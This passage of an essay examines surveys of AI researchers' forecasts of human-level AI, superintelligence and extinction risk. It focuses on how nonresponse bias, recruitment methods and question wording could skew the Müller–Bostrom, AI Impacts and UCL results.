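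The date is also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100. Someone who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and the chance of it by 2050 at half of that, or 40%. The overall chance is 20% by 2039, passes 50% in the late 2050s and reaches 60% by 2065. A footnote to the summary adds to the confusion by defining AGI as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

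The same wave repeated the six-level question about AI's impact by 2040, in which level 8 is an impact like that of electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these people answered the same question twice, a change of wording can't explain the rise, though the wording could still affect both averages.

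Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP would include tests of framing and that the results would follow. The institute's June 2026 summary of the eighth wave includes no such results. One useful test would be to ask half the participants when AGI will exist and the other half when most of the panel will agree that it does.

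## Do the people who refuse to answer skew the results?

Most people invited to these surveys never answer. Müller and Bostrom got no reply to 69% of their invitations, and AI Impacts got none to about 85% of its invitations in 2023. This matters little if the people who don't answer hold the same mix of opinions as those who do. But Dreyfus refused because he thought talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided, so he would probably have given it one of the lowest probabilities. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the sample leans towards believers and its average probabilities are too high, an error statisticians call nonresponse bias.

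Its size depends on two things:

error in the average = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

In the TOP100 group, 71% of people didn't reply. If their probabilities would have averaged 20 points lower than those of the people who did, the published average is about 14 points too high. If the two averages would have been the same, the missing replies cause no error. A low response rate therefore makes bias possible but doesn't show that there is any.

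Dreyfus's refusal hardly affected the result. The median of PT-AI's 43 answers is the 22nd from the bottom, and one more answer of 0% would have moved it half a place down the list. Any larger skew depends on how many of the other 44 non-respondents in that group agreed with him. Müller and Bostrom call his reply "characteristic", which suggests that he wasn't the only one, but they give no number. They also mention that a number of the non-respondents were from a workshop on the web and philosophy, which about 15 of the 88 people on the PT-AI list had come for. Some of them may have thought that a questionnaire about AI was not for them.

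### Twenty-eight emails and three replies

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the non-respondents thought. They randomly chose 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100 and "pressured" them by personal email, explaining that an answer would help reveal any bias. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they had written to a mailing list and could not tell who had replied.

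One person from PT-AI and two from the TOP100 eventually answered. Müller and Bostrom report how much these late answers differed from each group's earlier average, and adding the differences to those averages gives the approximate years. Each TOP100 year is the average of two people's answers.

| Late replies | Chance of HLMI | Compared with group's mean | Compared with group's median | Implied year |
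|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (1) | 10% | 12 years earlier | 8 years later | 2031 |
| PT-AI (1) | 50% | 9 years earlier | 55 years later | 2083 or 2103 |
| PT-AI (1) | 90% | 2 years earlier | 169 years later | 2245 or 2249 |
| TOP100 (2) | 10% | 19 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 2015 |
| TOP100 (2) | 50% | 47 years earlier | 25 years earlier | 2025 |
| TOP100 (2) | 90% | 138 years earlier | 40 years earlier | 2030 |

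(The PT-AI figures for a 50% chance imply two different years for one person's answer, so one of them may be a misprint.)

Müller and Bostrom admit that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment", but write that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. That is fair for the TOP100, whose two late respondents expected HLMI very early, giving it on average an even chance by 2025. It is not fair for PT-AI. A few very distant dates had pulled that group's mean far beyond its median, so its one late respondent could give a date earlier than the mean and still expect HLMI decades later than the typical member. Müller and Bostrom use medians for their main results, and compared with the median, this one reply supports the worry.

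Two replies from the TOP100 can't rule out much either. If 60% of its silent members were firm sceptics, and sceptics gave in to pressure as readily as everyone else, there would still be a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that neither of the two was a sceptic. If all 17 had replied and none had been a sceptic, the check would have ruled out much more, because that result would be unlikely if sceptics made up more than about 16% of the silent members.

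It is also doubtful that people who give in under pressure resemble those who never answer. A person who was too busy in May may answer a polite personal email in June, while someone who considers the questionnaire a waste of time has no reason to change his mind. Twenty-five of the 28 people still didn't answer when pressed, and they are the most likely to resemble Dreyfus. Müller and Bostrom also compare only the dates for HLMI and don't report what the three late respondents said about superintelligence, so their check can't show whether refusals skewed the figures of 10% and 75%.

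### How many sceptics would it take?

We can still calculate how much damage the missing sceptics could have done. In the TOP100, 29 people answered and 71 did not, and the median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 50%. Suppose that k of the 71 would have answered 0%, and that the other silent members resembled the people who replied. If all 100 answers were put in order, the k zeros would come first, so the middle of the whole group would be at this point among the answers actually received:

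(50 − k) ÷ (100 − k)

| Silent members who would have said 0% | Share of the 71 | Position of the true median among the answers received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50th percentile |
| 7 | 10% | 46th percentile |
| 14 | 20% | 42nd percentile |
| 25 | 35% | 33rd percentile |
| 50 | 70% | the median falls to 0% |

If 7 of the 71 people who didn't reply were sceptics, the true median would be only one or two places below the middle of the 29 ranked answers. Many people choose round numbers such as 50%, so the published figure might not change. To bring the median down to zero, about 50 of the 71 would have had to say 0%, or about 44 if 3 of the 29 respondents had also entered 0%. It's hard to believe that 70% of the people who didn't reply were that certain, given that most of those who did reply were not.

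People who believe superintelligence is coming may also be missing from the results. If 7 members who didn't answer would have said 100%, the true median would be at about the 54th percentile of the answers received.

Without any assumption about how nonrespondents would have answered, the range of possible results is so wide that it is almost useless. The mean for superintelligence within 30 years was 62% across all 170 responses. It would have been 19% if everyone else had answered 0%, and 88% if they had all answered 100%. If a tenth of the nonrespondents had answered 0% and the rest had resembled the respondents, the mean would have fallen by about four points, to 58%. Missing sceptics on that scale would matter less than the makeup of the sample, since giving the four groups equal weight lowers the headline 75% by about eleven points.

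A high response rate doesn't guarantee a representative sample. The AGI group had the highest rate of the four, 65%, but Müller and Bostrom suspected that it leaned towards early HLMI. Even if everyone in the group had replied, it would have been no more representative of AI researchers in general.

The invitation may have made the skew worse. It mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which would interest people who took the idea seriously and might put off those who did not. Members of the PT-AI and AGI groups also knew who had sent it, because they had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. But this did not necessarily keep critics away. Nearly half of PT-AI replied, although its members were often critical of large claims about easy progress, and a critic who has met the senders may be readier to argue with them than one who has not.

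### How ESPAI recruits

AI Impacts makes more effort to address this problem. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It reports that 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the last page.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, extinction or superintelligence. A sceptic who would throw away an email about superintelligence might well open this one. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered participants $50. In 2022, about 8% or 9% of people had responded before the reminders and roughly 17% after several of them, so about half of the respondents needed prompting. Comparing their answers with those of people who replied at once would be a simple way to look for bias, since reluctant respondents are probably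 more like the people who never reply.

Recipients could still have guessed what the survey was about. The invitation linked to earlier surveys, and some people know the organisers by name. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, reports that four people mentioned her in their written comments in 2024. In 2022 she tried different affiliations and logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates hardly differed between logos, and the differences between affiliations looked like noise.

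Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Equal response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people responded. A logo might attract 50 believers and drive away 50 sceptics, which would skew the results without changing the rate. Detecting that would require comparing the answers people gave after seeing each logo.

Sceptics evidently did not quit the 2023 survey in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction, since about 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most frequently skipped question, which 10% skipped, was about when machines would be able to take over the job of AI researcher.

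But this leaves out the roughly 500 people who looked at the questions and left without answering any. They made up about 15% of those who looked at the questions and 3% of those who did not take part. Recipients could see three pages before they had to answer anything, and human extinction appears only on the third, so many of these people had probably left before they saw it.

### Who stays away?

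For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up public information about many of the people who had not responded. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had taken part at similar rates, with two main exceptions. The overall response rate was 15%, but women responded at 66% of that rate (about 10%), and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84% of it (about 13%).

Women generally gave lower probabilities to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so their lower response rate makes the results look slightly more extreme. But only about 10% of the people invited were women. Responding at 66% of the base rate, they would make up about 7% of respondents, and restoring the missing three percentage points could barely change an average.

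A shortage of respondents with Asian degrees would skew the results in the opposite direction from a shortage of sceptics. As a group, respondents with Asian degrees expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. If people with Asian degrees made up 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of respondents. If they also put HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, correcting for the shortage would make the average date less than a year earlier.

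These checks can only cover traits that a researcher can look up, such as gender, degree and employer, and not people's estimates of the probability of superintelligence. Two people who share all three traits can disagree completely about that probability.

So Grace also looked for signs that people worried about AI were overrepresented. She thinks members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part, and a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample.

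This is good evidence that enthusiasts do not produce the 5% figure. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of missing sceptics, because removing believers from a sample does not add the people who never took part. Dreyfus had thought about machine intelligence for nearly fifty years, so he would have been in the group that had thought about it most if he had taken such a survey. Comparing casual and committed respondents therefore can't show what people like him would have said.

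### The ten per cent estimate

There is very little direct evidence about people who refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of non-respondents a link where they could quickly say why they did not want to take part, and 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research: campaigns to slow AI down, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". From this Grace suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she thinks even that is unlikely.

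Two out of 12 is 17%, not 10%. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%, even if the 12 were a random sample, which they were not. People with a strong objection are probably more likely to click a link to explain it, so 17% may be too high. But Grace points out that people who say they have no time might have made time if they had cared more about the subject.

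Refusers would make up 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts invited in 2023 if they were 10% of the people who did not respond. If they would all have put the chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI at 0%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. If they would also have given HLMI almost no chance in any year, the date for an even chance of HLMI would move from 2047 to about 2050. The two ways of asking for that date gave answers 17 years apart, so on this estimate the wording matters far more than the refusals.

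The survey's best-known figure is more sensitive to refusals. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if HLMI is built. If 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and they all put the chance below 5%, that share would fall to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. If 17% refused for that reason, as in Grace's tiny poll, the share would fall to just under 50%, and the median would drop below 5%. Grace is right that the effect on the median would be small, since it might only fall to 3% or 4%. But even a small drop below 5% would make it wrong to say that half of researchers see at least a 5% chance.

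These calculations assume the worst case for how the people who refuse would have answered, but some refuse for reasons that have little to do with their forecasts. Someone who refuses because they don't want surveys to help campaigns against AI might still expect superintelligence in ten years.

### The critics of ESPAI

Several researchers told Scientific American what they disliked about the 2023 survey, and their cases show that people can decline for different reasons. Thomas Dietterich's case is the closest to Dreyfus's. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. But he liked some of the questions, and he wanted researchers to assess each risk carefully instead of collecting guesses. We can't infer from this what date he would have given for HLMI.

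Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do answer get less email or are keen to be heard, and so tend to be more junior. That may well be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

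Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it might happen or what the imagined AI could do. His answers are still in the results, so a completed form does not mean the respondent approved of the questions.

Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had not included conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. People who publish only at those conferences didn't refuse to answer; they were never invited. The response rate can't show that they are missing, because it counts only people who were invited.

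The critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said some people in AI were uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk.

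Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce it. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

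This is a reasonable defence against the charge of slanting results on purpose, but not against the milder criticism that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to design and fund a survey that asks about it. That would affect the choice of questions even if nobody wanted to please a funder. The funding affects nonresponse only if recipients know about it and take it into account when deciding whether to respond. The vague invitation makes this less likely, though a researcher who distrusts effective altruism and recognises the name AI Impacts may well delete the email.

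### Is 15% a low response rate?

Other critics have objected to the response rate. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but only about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, 15% is respectable. It is also higher than the 5% that Grace and colleagues report for a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, in which 327 people out of a target population of 6,323 took part.

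The closest comparison is a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered, about 53% more than answered the 2023 ESPAI, but AI Impacts puts the response rate at only 4%, which implies about 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts also says that the team doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, did not select its population transparently and apparently excluded 20% of the completed forms. AI Impacts is comparing a rival survey with its own, but the difference in response rates is large and favours the ESPAI. When 96% of the people invited don't answer, the result is off by almost the full difference between them and the respondents.

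The results of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seem to contradict ESPAI's. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question in the subtitle, "Our survey suggests not". Nonresponse to one survey or the other would be an easy explanation. Recipients who distrust talk of extinction may be more willing to help a centre named for responsible innovation, like the UCL team's, than a group known for asking about extinction.

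But the questions could produce the contradiction even without nonresponse bias. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of mass disinformation may well name disinformation as the bigger worry. One survey would count that person as unconcerned about extinction, while the other would record an answer equal to its 5% median.

Who replies can still matter a lot in such a survey. In an article on the results, Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI were closer to the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. A figure for "AI researchers" as a whole therefore depends on how many respondents came from industry and how many from academia.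 The survey team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views in the field, and called for more research on a wider community, though a larger survey would capture that range only if less vocal people in the field responded.

The same caution applies to newer headlines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The article's opening summary presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but a majority of the replies is not enough to show that. Suppose 55% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping and the response rate was 15%, as in ESPAI. Then about 8% of the people invited are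 known to hold this view, about 7% are known not to, and the other 85% have not said. The majority would be more convincing if the invitation was vague, like ESPAI's, because one that mentioned slowing AI down would have given campaigners a special reason to reply.
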